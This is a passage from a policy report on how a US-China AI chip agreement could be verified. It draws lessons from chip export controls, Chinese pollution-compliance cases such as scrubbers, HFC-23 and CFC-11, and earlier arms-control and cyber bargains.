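| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | Reportedly almost no large-scale demand |
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | Epoch AI's median for 2024 is 159,000 H100-equivalents |
| April to July 2025 | No new H20s without a licence | Over $1 billion of chips in three months |
| July to December 2025 | H20, though Beijing limited purchases | Demand seemed to fall at first; nobody knows whether it recovered |
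| From December 2025 | H200 under licence, with few deliveries | No estimate that separates the effect of the licences |

Nobody knows whether legal supply reduced smuggling. The first row is the best evidence that it can, but Chinese companies also wanted far fewer AI chips in 2023 than in 2025. In 2024, smuggling continued alongside legal sales of the H20, and most of the smuggled chips were stronger than the H20. Even during the H20 ban, the most popular smuggled chip was the B200, which is much faster than the H20, so lifting the ban would not have satisfied those buyers. Legal sales probably reduce smuggling most when the legal chip is nearly as good as the smuggled one. The H200 is now well behind Nvidia's newest products, so its position is closer to the H20's than to the H800's.

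Black-market prices could better show whether buyers are switching from smuggled chips to legal ones. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If that premium fell in the months after large legal deliveries, and not just because a newer chip had come out, that would be fairly good evidence of switching.

The H200 licences made part of the market easier to see. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship over 3.4 million chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals covered the H200 and a similar AMD chip, and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. About 31% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. An H200 does arithmetic about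 as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would have provided more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

Most of those chips probably never arrived. A Commerce official told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped, although AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. The licence data therefore show who wanted chips and who had permission to buy them, but not where any chip is running. The data became public only because a congressional committee released them, six months after the period ended.

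Until Washington's rule of 16 November 2026 on remote access, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Stanciuc (2026), *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. The new export licences for five countries may make smuggling through Southeast Asia harder. But rented chips were the easiest for an outsider to monitor, because they stayed abroad with a company that knew its customer. Some of those customers may now turn to smugglers or to Huawei, though it is too early to tell how many.

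In the four years after October 2022, Washington tightened or loosened the main rules on chip sales to China at least five times. A Chinese company that planned its data centres around permitted chips would have had to revise the plan almost every year. According to Stanciuc, China's commerce ministry complained that the latest rule went against agreements between the two presidents. The White House adviser Kevin Hassett has since said that controls will tighten further if Washington confirms that some of the most advanced chips reached China. Lawful buyers would then face tighter limits because of smuggling, which would weaken their reason to follow the rules.

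Chinese experts mostly describe the cut-off as a nuisance that will help domestic suppliers. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that companies that had planned to run models on H200s will have to change their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute thinks Ascend and Cambricon chips can already do much of that work. Xiang Ligang, another telecoms expert, is less optimistic about training and expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last "quite some time". A state newspaper has an interest in making the substitutes sound good, but if Ma and Chen are even roughly right, Chinese companies will apply for fewer American chips each year, and Washington will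 learn less from their applications.

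## Pollution measurements: equipment switched off and banned production hidden

Pollution rules resemble a chip deal more closely than American export controls do, because Beijing wrote or accepted the pollution rules, and in several cases Chinese companies received money to comply. Scientists have also checked some of the results with instruments the companies did not control.

### Paid for having scrubbers

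A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide, a cause of smog and acid rain, from the exhaust gas of a coal-fired power plant. In the most common type, pumps spray limestone slurry through the gas, and the sulphur ends up in gypsum. A well-maintained scrubber removes 90 to 95% of the sulphur dioxide. But running it takes limestone, labour and about 1% of the plant's electricity, so a manager can save money by switching it off.

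According to *China's rapid deployment of SO2 scrubbers*, China added scrubbers to more than 100,000 megawatts of power plant capacity in 2006 and again in 2007. Each year's additions matched the entire scrubber capacity of the United States. The government paid for the scrubbers through the price of electricity. From 2004, new plants with scrubbers earned an extra $2.20 per megawatt-hour, and in 2006 the government extended this premium to older plants that added them.

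Xu's *Environmental Policy and Air Pollution in China* reports that running a scrubber cost between $1.80 and $4.10 per megawatt-hour at a handful of plants. A plant that left its scrubber off could therefore collect the premium and save the running cost, and many did. In Jiangsu province, plants reported until mid-2007 that their scrubbers ran more than 90% of the time, but later checks put the figure at about 60%. Scrubbers that did run often removed less than they should have. In early 2007, Jiangsu plants with scrubbers removed only about a third of their sulphur dioxide, while the official national figure for that year was 73%. Jiangsu had a fairly good environmental record, so other provinces may have done worse.

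Xu learned from interviews and official penalty notices how plants evaded sulphur dioxide controls. Some sent exhaust gas through bypass ducts meant for breakdowns. Others kept a pile of low-sulphur coal for inspection days. Many could bring an idle scrubber to full power in half an hour, so an inspector who gave notice would find it working. In 2008 the authorities caught three plants that had capped the sulphur dioxide concentration their monitors could report.

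The premium also encouraged bad equipment. Some managers never intended to run their scrubbers and understated the sulphur in their coal to get a cheaper design. Several companies later had to rebuild the absorber tower, the most expensive part of a scrubber. A chip deal that paid Huawei for including a governance feature in the design could similarly produce a feature that passes its first test and works poorly afterwards.

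### Penalties tied to running time

In 2007 Beijing tied the premium to operation. A plant paid no penalty if its scrubber ran at least 90% of the time, $2.20 per megawatt-hour if it ran between 80% and 90%, and $11 if it ran less than that. A plant caught cheating also had to return the premium and pay the ordinary fee for its emissions. In Xu's analysis, running the scrubber is the better choice when the chance of detection is higher than

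running cost / (premium + emission fee + penalty).

This is the one-shot condition from game theory, with the running cost as the gain from cheating. For a plant burning low-sulphur coal, the running cost is $2.20, the premium is $2.20 and the emission fee is $0.70. The government would have to catch 76% of cheating to make honesty pay without the $11 penalty, but only 16% with it. Xu's own figures after the change are 26% for a plant burning high-sulphur coal and about one in seven for two others.

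The state owned nearly all of these plants, so a fine mostly moved public money around. The rules therefore also threatened managers with dismissal. One interviewee told Xu that "the money is not theirs, but the positions are". At one plant Xu visited, a generating unit had stood idle for weeks because its scrubber was broken, although the plant would have earned more by running the unit and paying the fine. Similarly, executives at Chinese chipmakers with state owners, when deciding whether to leave a feature off, might care more about losing their jobs than about the company losing a subsidy.

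Beijing improved monitoring at the same time. Continuous monitors in the chimneys sent their readings to environmental bureaus and electricity grid companies. Officials from four levels of government inspected the plants, often without warning, which made it harder to bribe them all. They also compared records that a cheating plant would have to falsify consistently, because the sulphur in the coal determines how much limestone a scrubber needs, usually within a few per cent, and how much gypsum it produces. Managers had to keep their limestone receipts, and the authorities treated fake receipts as financial fraud.

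According to provincial data, after July 2007 most scrubbers in Jiangsu ran more than 90% of the time and removed more than 90% of the sulphur dioxide. It is hard to tell how much the penalty contributed, because the monitors, the inspections, a higher emission fee and a national target for cutting sulphur all took effect at around the same time. It also helped that inspectors had few sites to watch, since only 503 coal plants had scrubbers at the end of 2009.

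Xu also modelled how inspection works when there are far more polluters. In the model, inspectors use a cheap test, such as satellite data, to pick out suspects and then visit them. With 40,000 inspectors, compliance settles at either about 27% or nearly 100%, depending on how many firms comply at the start. Cheating is unprofitable when few firms do it, because inspectors can visit most of the suspects, but it continues when most firms cheat because there are too many suspects to visit. The parameters are partly guesses, but the result is a good argument for inspecting heavily in the first months of a chip deal, before companies learn that they can ignore it.

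### Chimney monitors against a satellite

In July 2014, stricter sulphur dioxide limits took effect for China's existing coal plants. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from the plants' continuous monitors with a NASA satellite's measurements of the air above them.

They collected hourly readings from 256 plants in four provinces. Across all the plants, the recorded concentration of sulphur dioxide fell by about 14% after the deadline. For the satellite comparison, they kept only 35 fairly isolated plants, each with at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres, so that emissions from other power stations would not obscure the plants' own. They then estimated how much each measure changed at the deadline, allowing for the season and the weather.

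| Where the plant was | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Fall recorded by the plants' monitors | Fall measured by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted regions | 200 | 33% | 21% |
| "Key" regions, polluted and populous | 50 | 51% | None |

The satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources, so it should show a smaller fall than the monitors do. In the less polluted regions, the fall it measured was about 64% of the fall the monitors recorded. At that ratio, the satellite should have shown a drop of about 33% in the key regions, given the fall that plants reported there. It showed almost no change, and a drop that large is well outside the margin of error.

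Karplus and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the mismatch. Nearby factories had not increased their emissions, and neither winter heating nor neighbouring power plants accounted for it. In the key regions, plants also tended to report much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data. The remaining explanations were that plants falsified or left out readings, or that they moved production to units without monitors. The key-region result is good evidence that some plants misreported, but its sample of 190 monthly readings, probably from only about seven plants, is too small to show reliably how many did.

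Many plants in the key regions evidently did not falsify their data, since their own monitors showed compliance falling from 100% to around 50% when the stricter limit took effect. Falsification seems to have become more attractive where the limit was hardest to meet, and the penalty for false data had been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit. The same could happen with chips if a feature slowed them down a lot and the fine for a false attestation was small. Someone other than the owner or the manufacturer would also need to take a second measurement, as NASA did for the plants.

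### HFC-23: credits for destroying waste

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and an ingredient of some plastics, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, factories in China and other developing countries could earn carbon credits by burning this gas and sell them to buyers in rich countries. The scheme counted each tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

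The credits could make the waste more valuable than the product. Suppose a credit for one tonne of carbon dioxide sold for $10, and 2% of a factory's output was the waste gas HFC-23. For every tonne of refrigerant it made, the factory would earn about $2,300 from burning the waste. If the refrigerant sold for $1,500, the factory would have reason to make more of it than anyone wanted. It could also earn about $1,200 more per tonne by running the process less carefully and letting the waste rise to 3%. The scheme tried to prevent this by admitting only existing factories and capping the quantities that could earn credits, but a factory still had no reason to produce less waste than the cap allowed. A scheme that paid for each verified chip would need a similar cap.

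The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013, but the incinerators remained. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that incinerators can destroy 99.9% of HFC-23 at little cost if factories run them properly, and that only about two dozen factories in China make the gas. China reported large cuts in emissions from 2015 onwards. In 2021 it joined the Kigali Amendment, which added HFC-23 to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. That year its environment ministry also told factories to stop releasing the gas.

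Air measurements did not match the reports. Gosan, a monitoring station on a South Korean island, collects air that has blown across eastern China. A study based on its samples found that emissions from eastern China kept rising after 2015 and reached about 9,500 tonnes in 2019, or 94% of East Asia's total (described in Undark, 2023). Over those five years, measured emissions exceeded the expected amount by nearly 24,000 tonnes. The scientists thought the gas more likely came from known factories than secret ones, either because the factories were not destroying it or because they had miscounted how much they destroyed. An official at China's environment ministry said the ministry was looking into it.

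More recently, *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024), a study led by Ben Adam of the University of Bristol, estimates that global emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, still five times what countries had reported for 2021. EHN's *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* puts eastern China's share at 40%, or about 5,600 tonnes. Adam's team concluded that sources other than HCFC-22 factories could explain only a small part of the gap between estimated and reported emissions, though this estimate is very uncertain.

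The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 report for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The worldwide gap between measured and expected HFC-23 emissions grew from 2015 to 2018, just as a few developing countries reported destroying more of the gas. If they had destroyed it, the gap should not have grown. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) monitored the air at a site in China's Pearl River Delta for two years and found about 20% more HFC-23 than at a background station in Ireland, though measurements from one city site can't show how much each factory released.

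Of the three pollution cases, this one most resembles a chip feature that its owner has switched off. The equipment was in place, outsiders had helped pay for it, and it cost little to run, but factories lost much of their reason to run it when the payments for destroying the gas ended. The rules were also weak. The treaty requires destruction only "to the extent practicable", and EHN reports that nobody was yet enforcing China's newer draft rules. Scientists had already been measuring the gap for years, so good measurements alone were not enough to make factories comply.

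### CFC-11: the hidden workshops

CFC-11 is a gas that factories used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010 because it destroys ozone. The Multilateral Fund, which rich countries pay into, helped Chinese companies close their CFC production and switch to substitutes.

In May 2018, scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before. They suspected new production in East Asia. A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the gas to its source. They took measurements at Gosan and at Hateruma, an island in southern Japan, and used weather models to work out where each polluted plume had come from. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature’s 18 February 2021* (2021),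 from the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, gives the later figures:

| Period | Global emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (global figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The evidence of where the gas came from is strong but incomplete. The extra gas came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces, but the two stations can detect emissions well only from eastern China, and nobody has found the source of the rest of the global increase. A plume also shows where gas escaped, which may not be where a factory made it. The three illegal workshops that China later reported were in Liaoning and Henan.

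Scientists know less about how much CFC-11 was produced than about how much was released, because most of it stays in the foam and leaks out over decades. NOAA reports that the stock of unreleased gas in eastern China was about 75,000 tonnes larger in 2019 than before 2013, with a range of 46,000 to 112,000. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material, rose and fell in a similar pattern, which made new production a much better explanation than old foam leaking faster.

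Air samples could not identify who was responsible, and the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* states that the study cannot determine which industries released the CFC-11. The evidence about companies came from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group whose investigators bought and tested foam ingredients in China. According to Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, the agency's explanation was that stricter building standards and the phase-out of a substitute had raised the price of legal foaming agents, so foam makers secretly went back to CFC-11. Many of them were small firms and therefore hard to police.

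At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegate called the group's report "baseless accusations" and said China's own investigation did not support it. A later Chinese embassy letter, which the Environmental Investigation Agency published, confirmed CFC-11 at one of the 19 companies under investigation and reported two illegal producers. By November, China was describing its own monitoring system as "extremely weak".

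China set out its response in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials found one workshop behind a seafood plant and two more in idle factory buildings. They inspected 1,172 companies in 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about 230,000 yuan each. They seized 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the workshops, less than 1% of the extra gas that had been escaping from eastern China each year. Inspectors probably missed many producers, even though a workshop might hold only a few weeks' output.

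Controlling the raw material, carbon tetrachloride, may have done more than the raids to stop the banned production. Only 16 Chinese companies produced it, as a by-product of other chemicals. The environment ministry stationed inspectors at all 16 and ordered the companies to install meters that measured their output continuously. Ten refrigerant producers also funded rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for informants. A chip deal could control high-bandwidth memory the way China controlled carbon tetrachloride, as long as few companies make it.

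Emissions from eastern China fell below their earlier level by 2019, but enforcement may not be the only cause. NOAA's account dates the drop in production to 2017 and 2018, so it may have begun before the scandal. According to Dialogue Earth, the ministry had already issued a document stressing strict controls in January 2018. The risk of losing funding may also have helped. Yang reports that Japan questioned whether it could keep supporting the Multilateral Fund at the same level if recipients were still producing CFC-11. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* says that involving the fund in a review of the violations made financial penalties possible. China still had money to lose because the fund was also paying to phase out other chemicals.

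Nothing in this record suggests Beijing ordered anyone to produce CFC-11. The workshops were small and hid from the Chinese authorities as well as from foreigners, and the foam makers had an ordinary commercial motive. Hu Min, a consultant quoted by Dialogue Earth, called the episode a one-off that reflected weak enforcement. The later HFC-23 findings are consistent with weak enforcement, but they make "one-off" hard to accept. Central officials have less of an excuse for HFC-23, because they knew where the factories were and reported the totals abroad.

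### An idle feature leaves no plume

CFC-11 and HFC-23 drift to islands where foreign scientists can collect them without Beijing's permission or a list of factories. A chip releases nothing that would show whether its location check is on or off. It draws roughly the same power and gives off the same heat either way.

The comparison of limestone with sulphur is also hard to adapt to chips, because a working scrubber uses up tonnes of material, while a chip uses almost no energy to sign a message. Inspectors would instead need random samples, continuous records and sensors inside the building, which would require China's consent. The air measurements were also far too slow for catching a covert AI project. CFC-11 emissions began to rise around 2013, but scientists didn't report the problem until 2018.

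Beijing's interests might also be different under a chip deal. In the pollution cases, it wanted cleaner air and a good reputation under the Montreal Protocol, so once the evidence was strong enough, it had reason to act against the companies. If Beijing ordered a covert chip project, the officials who would normally raid an illegal workshop would protect the project. The pollution record is therefore much better evidence of how companies and local officials would act under a chip deal than of how the central government would.

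The pollution cases suggest that some companies would leave features off without any order from Beijing, especially if the features were costly and the payment covered only installation. Beijing's reaction would help inspectors tell such cases from a state programme. In the CFC-11 case, Beijing took about four months to go from denouncing the accusations to admitting weak monitoring and reporting raids. A chip deal could set a similar deadline before suspending any reward.

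## Case histories: earlier bargains that rewarded compliance

The factories that switched off scrubbers or made banned gases were mostly breaking Beijing's own rules. In a bargain between governments over weapons or spying, a government may itself break the promise it made. The United States made such a bargain with North Korea in 1994, and several with China over missile exports, commercial hacking and visits to companies that import American technology.

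### North Korea's frozen plutonium and hidden uranium

The Agreed Framework, signed on 21 October 1994, ended a crisis that began when North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea agreed to stop running its small reactor and its plutonium-reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and to stop building two larger reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium would build two reactors less useful for making weapons, and supply heavy fuel oil until the first was ready.

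The *Agreed Framework*, as published in the PA-X Peace Agreements Database, calls for oil deliveries to begin within three months. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, gives the schedule as 150,000 tons by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that. But Congress had to approve the money every year, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) reports that the yearly cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million.

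The reactors were the larger reward, at an estimated cost of about $4.6 billion. They fell far behind schedule: the consortium poured the first concrete in August 2002, a year before the target date for finishing the first reactor. The Arms Control Association puts the earliest realistic completion date at 2008, and the Congressional Research Service expected completion well after 2010.

This delay also held up the inspections. North Korea didn't have to account fully for its past plutonium production until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, though it had to do so before the key nuclear parts arrived. The CIA estimated that one or two weapons' worth of plutonium was missing from the accounts, and inspectors needed three to four years to investigate. A chip deal would repeat this mistake if it postponed the count of China's existing chips until China had received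 most of the reward.

While the plutonium plants stood idle, North Korea worked on uranium enrichment, a different route to a bomb. Enrichment uses centrifuges, which fit in ordinary-looking buildings, and the inspectors at Yongbyon had no right to search for them elsewhere. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment by name, but it committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. That agreement had no working inspections.

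American intelligence agencies found signs of the enrichment programme in 2002. American officials said that North Korean officials had admitted to it at a meeting on 4 October. North Korea at first denied making the admission but later acknowledged the programme. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant, which removed any doubt that it could enrich uranium but did not reveal how far the work had progressed by 2002.

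The deal then collapsed within three months. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November 2002, North Korea announced in December that it would restart its plutonium plants, and the inspectors had to leave on 31 December. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could return to plutonium quickly because the spent fuel from its reactor was still in the country. The United States had paid to seal the fuel in containers, but North Korea did not have to give it up until parts for the new reactors arrived. The CIA thought the fuel contained enough plutonium for several weapons. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

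Stopping the oil punished North Korea for the uranium programme but also led it to end the plutonium freeze, which it had been observing. The consortium did not suspend work on the reactors until December 2003. Some American officials had wanted the deal to end. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for". Washington could instead have kept supplying oil in return for the plutonium freeze and pressed for a halt to work on the reactors, though nobody knows whether North Korea would have accepted this.

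People still dispute whether the United States helped cause the violation by delivering late. Those who think it did can point to the delayed reactors and the slow improvement in relations. The United States had promised to reduce trade barriers but did not ease its main sanctions until June 2000. In January 2002 President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", which the North Korean government cited as a breach of the American security promise.

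The late reactors probably weren't North Korea's original motive for the enrichment programme, because it is generally thought to have sought centrifuge technology from Pakistan in the late 1990s, when oil was arriving and the first reactor was not yet due. The delay may have made North Korea less willing to give the programme up, but it caused some of that delay itself, notably by test-firing a long-range missile in 1998. A government that doubted the reactors would ever arrive had good reason to keep a secret reserve, but so did one that planned to cheat from the start, and the record isn't enough to separate the two motives.

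The freeze still achieved a lot. Thomas Hubbard, an American ambassador to South Korea who had helped negotiate the deal, concluded in 2003 that North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then without it. That is an upper estimate, but even a tenth of that number would have been a serious danger. The plants under inspection stayed shut for eight years while North Korea cheated elsewhere. A chip deal that monitored only SMIC's known fabs could have the same result, with China complying at those fabs and cheating elsewhere.

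### Missile exports and the meaning of "300 kilometres"

China's promises about missiles brought it rewards much sooner, but China and the United States disagreed about what it had promised. China was not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among supplier countries that restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for transferring missile technology to Pakistan. China promised to follow the regime's guidelines, first orally and then in writing in February 1992, and the United States lifted the sanctions the next month.

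The second reward Washington could offer was permission to launch American commercial satellites on Chinese rockets. American satellite makers wanted to use these rockets because they were inexpensive, but each launch needed an American export licence. China's space industry, which was closely connected to its missile industry, stood to gain if China limited its missile exports enough to satisfy Washington.

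American intelligence agencies soon reported that China had shipped M-11 missiles or their parts to Pakistan. China said the M-11 was outside the guidelines because its range was less than 300 kilometres. But that was its range with a payload of about 800 kilograms, and it could fly further with 500. Washington imposed sanctions again in August 1993, for transfers of missile-related equipment. A formal finding that Pakistan had received complete missiles would have required heavier sanctions, and for years American officials said the evidence did not meet the standard for one.

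In October 1994 China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of reaching 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload, and Washington again lifted the sanctions. The new wording covered the range a missile could reach with a lighter load, whatever range the seller advertised. Chip negotiators could similarly define a chip by the speed its hardware could reach, so that a manufacturer could not escape the rules by disabling some of its functions before sale and restoring them later.

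The promise covered complete missiles more clearly than parts or technical help. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and said it would publish a list of controlled exports. Washington waived sanctions for earlier transfers and said it would resume processing licences for satellite launches. Less than a year later, it imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. Beijing argued that contracts from before the promise were exempt, much as Moscow had defended the missiles it transferred before the INF Treaty. China published its control list in August 2002, but the satellite launches did not resume.

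China did become more restrained and largely stopped selling complete missiles of the banned size, but some of its companies went on supplying components and expertise. Complete missiles were easier to identify and harder to explain away, so this pattern may reflect the risk of being caught as well as a change of policy. American pressure was one influence, but China also wanted better relations with its neighbours and a reputation as a responsible power.

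In 1992, 1994 and 2000, the United States lifted or waived sanctions on China in exchange for a promise that overlapped with the previous one. If a country can expect relief each time it renews a promise, the only penalty for a violation is sanctions that last until the next negotiation.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments. China received no payment, and its main benefit was that Washington held back the sanctions it had been openly preparing against Chinese companies in the weeks before the summit.

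Outsiders could measure part of the result without China's help, because hackers leave traces on their victims' computers. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that intrusions it attributed to groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the September 2015 understanding, so the understanding can't have caused the first part of the decline, though it may have helped sustain it.

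Several other things may also have caused the drop. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, which showed that Washington could identify individual hackers. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption, so officers had less freedom to hack companies for private profit. China's civilian intelligence service also took over some of the work, and its hackers were generally more careful. FireEye counted only the intrusions it could detect and attribute, so fewer easily detected attacks would lower its count even if skilled hackers stole just as much.

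The fall did not last. By late 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency had said publicly that China was violating the understanding, and prosecutors charged two more alleged hackers that December. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Washington had justified its broad tariffs partly by citing Chinese hacking of American companies. The United States was therefore already penalising China for the behaviour it had promised to stop.

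The promise was hard to apply to some of the later hacking. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that the 2015 meeting had raised hopes of restraint but that there was now less optimism. Lohn was unsure whether those hopes extended to the theft of US government personnel records and credit data on about half of all Americans, or to intrusions into critical infrastructure. All of these could serve military or intelligence purposes, and the understanding allowed hacking for those purposes.

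A rule that depends on purpose is hard to enforce because an investigator can find out what a hacker took without learning who used it or why. A chip deal that allowed ungoverned chips for defence but banned them for commercial AI would have the same problem. A limit on the number of exempt chips would be easier to check.

### A deadline for inspections in China

American export officials sometimes conduct end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to confirm that sensitive goods have reached the right place and are being used for the declared purpose. *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) reports that Chinese authorities hindered these checks for years, until the two governments reached an agreement in April 2004. The checks then became more routine, but they depended on Chinese consent and eventually stopped.

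By October 2022, the Chinese government had not allowed an end-use check in over two years, according to *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (Axelrod, 2023), testimony to Congress by the official then in charge of export enforcement. On 7 October 2022, Axelrod's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set a deadline for its requests. If a foreign government failed to arrange a check within 60 days, the bureau would put the importer on its Unverified List. After another 60 days, it would start the process of moving the importer to the stricter Entity List.

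Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that the second period began at once for companies already on the Unverified List. The bureau had just added 31 Chinese organisations to that list and removed nine, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List; Clarifications to Activities and Criteria* (2022). The additions included Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading memory chip maker, and a company in the Naura group, which makes chip equipment. A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods, but its suppliers lose some licence exemptions and need a signed statement from it. The government may refuse by default the licences that suppliers need to sell to a company on the Entity List.

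The process started automatically, but each addition to the Entity List requires a majority vote among several departments. Washington could therefore hold back, but China had to assume that a long refusal would probably be damaging.

The 60 days for companies already on the list ran out on 6 December. By then China's commerce ministry had shown a "change in attitude", according to Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022). On 16 December the bureau removed 26 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after verifying them, as recorded in its *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). The bureau's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) announced the removal of another 27 in August 2023. Axelrod said that more than 130 checks in China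 were completed in fiscal year 2023, the most ever, and that they had cleared the backlog.

The policy was Axelrod's own, but the timing supports the claim that it worked. Russia, where the same rule applied, is a rough comparison. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) reports that nine Russian organisations were moved to the Entity List because their government kept blocking checks. Russia was already under severe sanctions for invading Ukraine and had much less American trade left to protect.

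Passing a check did not protect a company from other restrictions. In December 2022, the United States added Yangtze Memory and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a maker of lithography machines, to the Entity List for reasons unrelated to blocked checks. The policy also did not end the problem of unverified buyers. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023) reports that 13 more Chinese entities were added to that list in December 2023.

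### What the visits could not see

More visits did not mean that American officials could see much of what happened to their exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts the checks that the bureau approved for goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year | Checks approved | Exports per check |
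|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | about 10,300 |

These figures don't match Axelrod's because they include Hong Kong and approved checks that were never carried out, and exclude checks made before shipment. The ratios also make coverage look worse than it was, since most exports were ordinary goods and the bureau tried to check the risky ones. It may not have chosen well, though, as the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found weaknesses in how the bureau picked high-risk shipments in a separate audit of controls on Russia and Belarus.

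Checks in China also had to take place within 180 days of shipment, compared with up to five years in other countries, according to Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach to Preventing PRC Access*. These figures come from a congressional report that argued for a more aggressive policy towards China, as Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS* notes. Under that limit, a buyer could show a machine to an inspector in the fifth month and move it in the seventh with little fear of a second visit. The visits covered only goods subject to American export rules, so they could reveal little about how many chips a Chinese fab was making.

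The auditors found that the bureau's follow-up was also poor. Of the 642 checks approved over the five years, 99 stayed open for months or years. Officials never carried out 23 of those 99. They missed their deadlines for closing the other 76, and 38 of those stayed open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, officials failed to put the Chinese parties on an internal watch list. The bureau's managers learned of the open cases only from the auditors, partly because the bureau's computer system could not send reminders.

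The bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations but objected to their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement. The bureau's deadline put pressure on the Chinese government to allow checks, but nothing forced American officials to carry them out or act on what they found. A chip deal would need deadlines for the inspectors too, and someone outside the inspecting agency to confirm that they met them.

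### Comparing the four bargains

| Bargain | Reward and its timing | Clarity of the promise | Access | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework | Oil early; reactors years late | Clear on plutonium; the uranium ban was in another agreement | Inspectors at the frozen plants only | A political decision to stop the oil, after which the deal collapsed |
| Missile pledges | Sanctions relief soon after each promise | Disputed, especially on range and parts | None; the United States relied on intelligence | Sanctions required by law, with room for delay and waivers |
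| Cyber understanding | Threatened sanctions held back at once | Clear wording, but it depended on the hacker's purpose | None in China; evidence from victims' computers | None specified |
| End-use checks | Removal from a list after a successful check | Very clear: allow a visit within 60 days | Selected importers, with Chinese consent | A deadline started the listing process |

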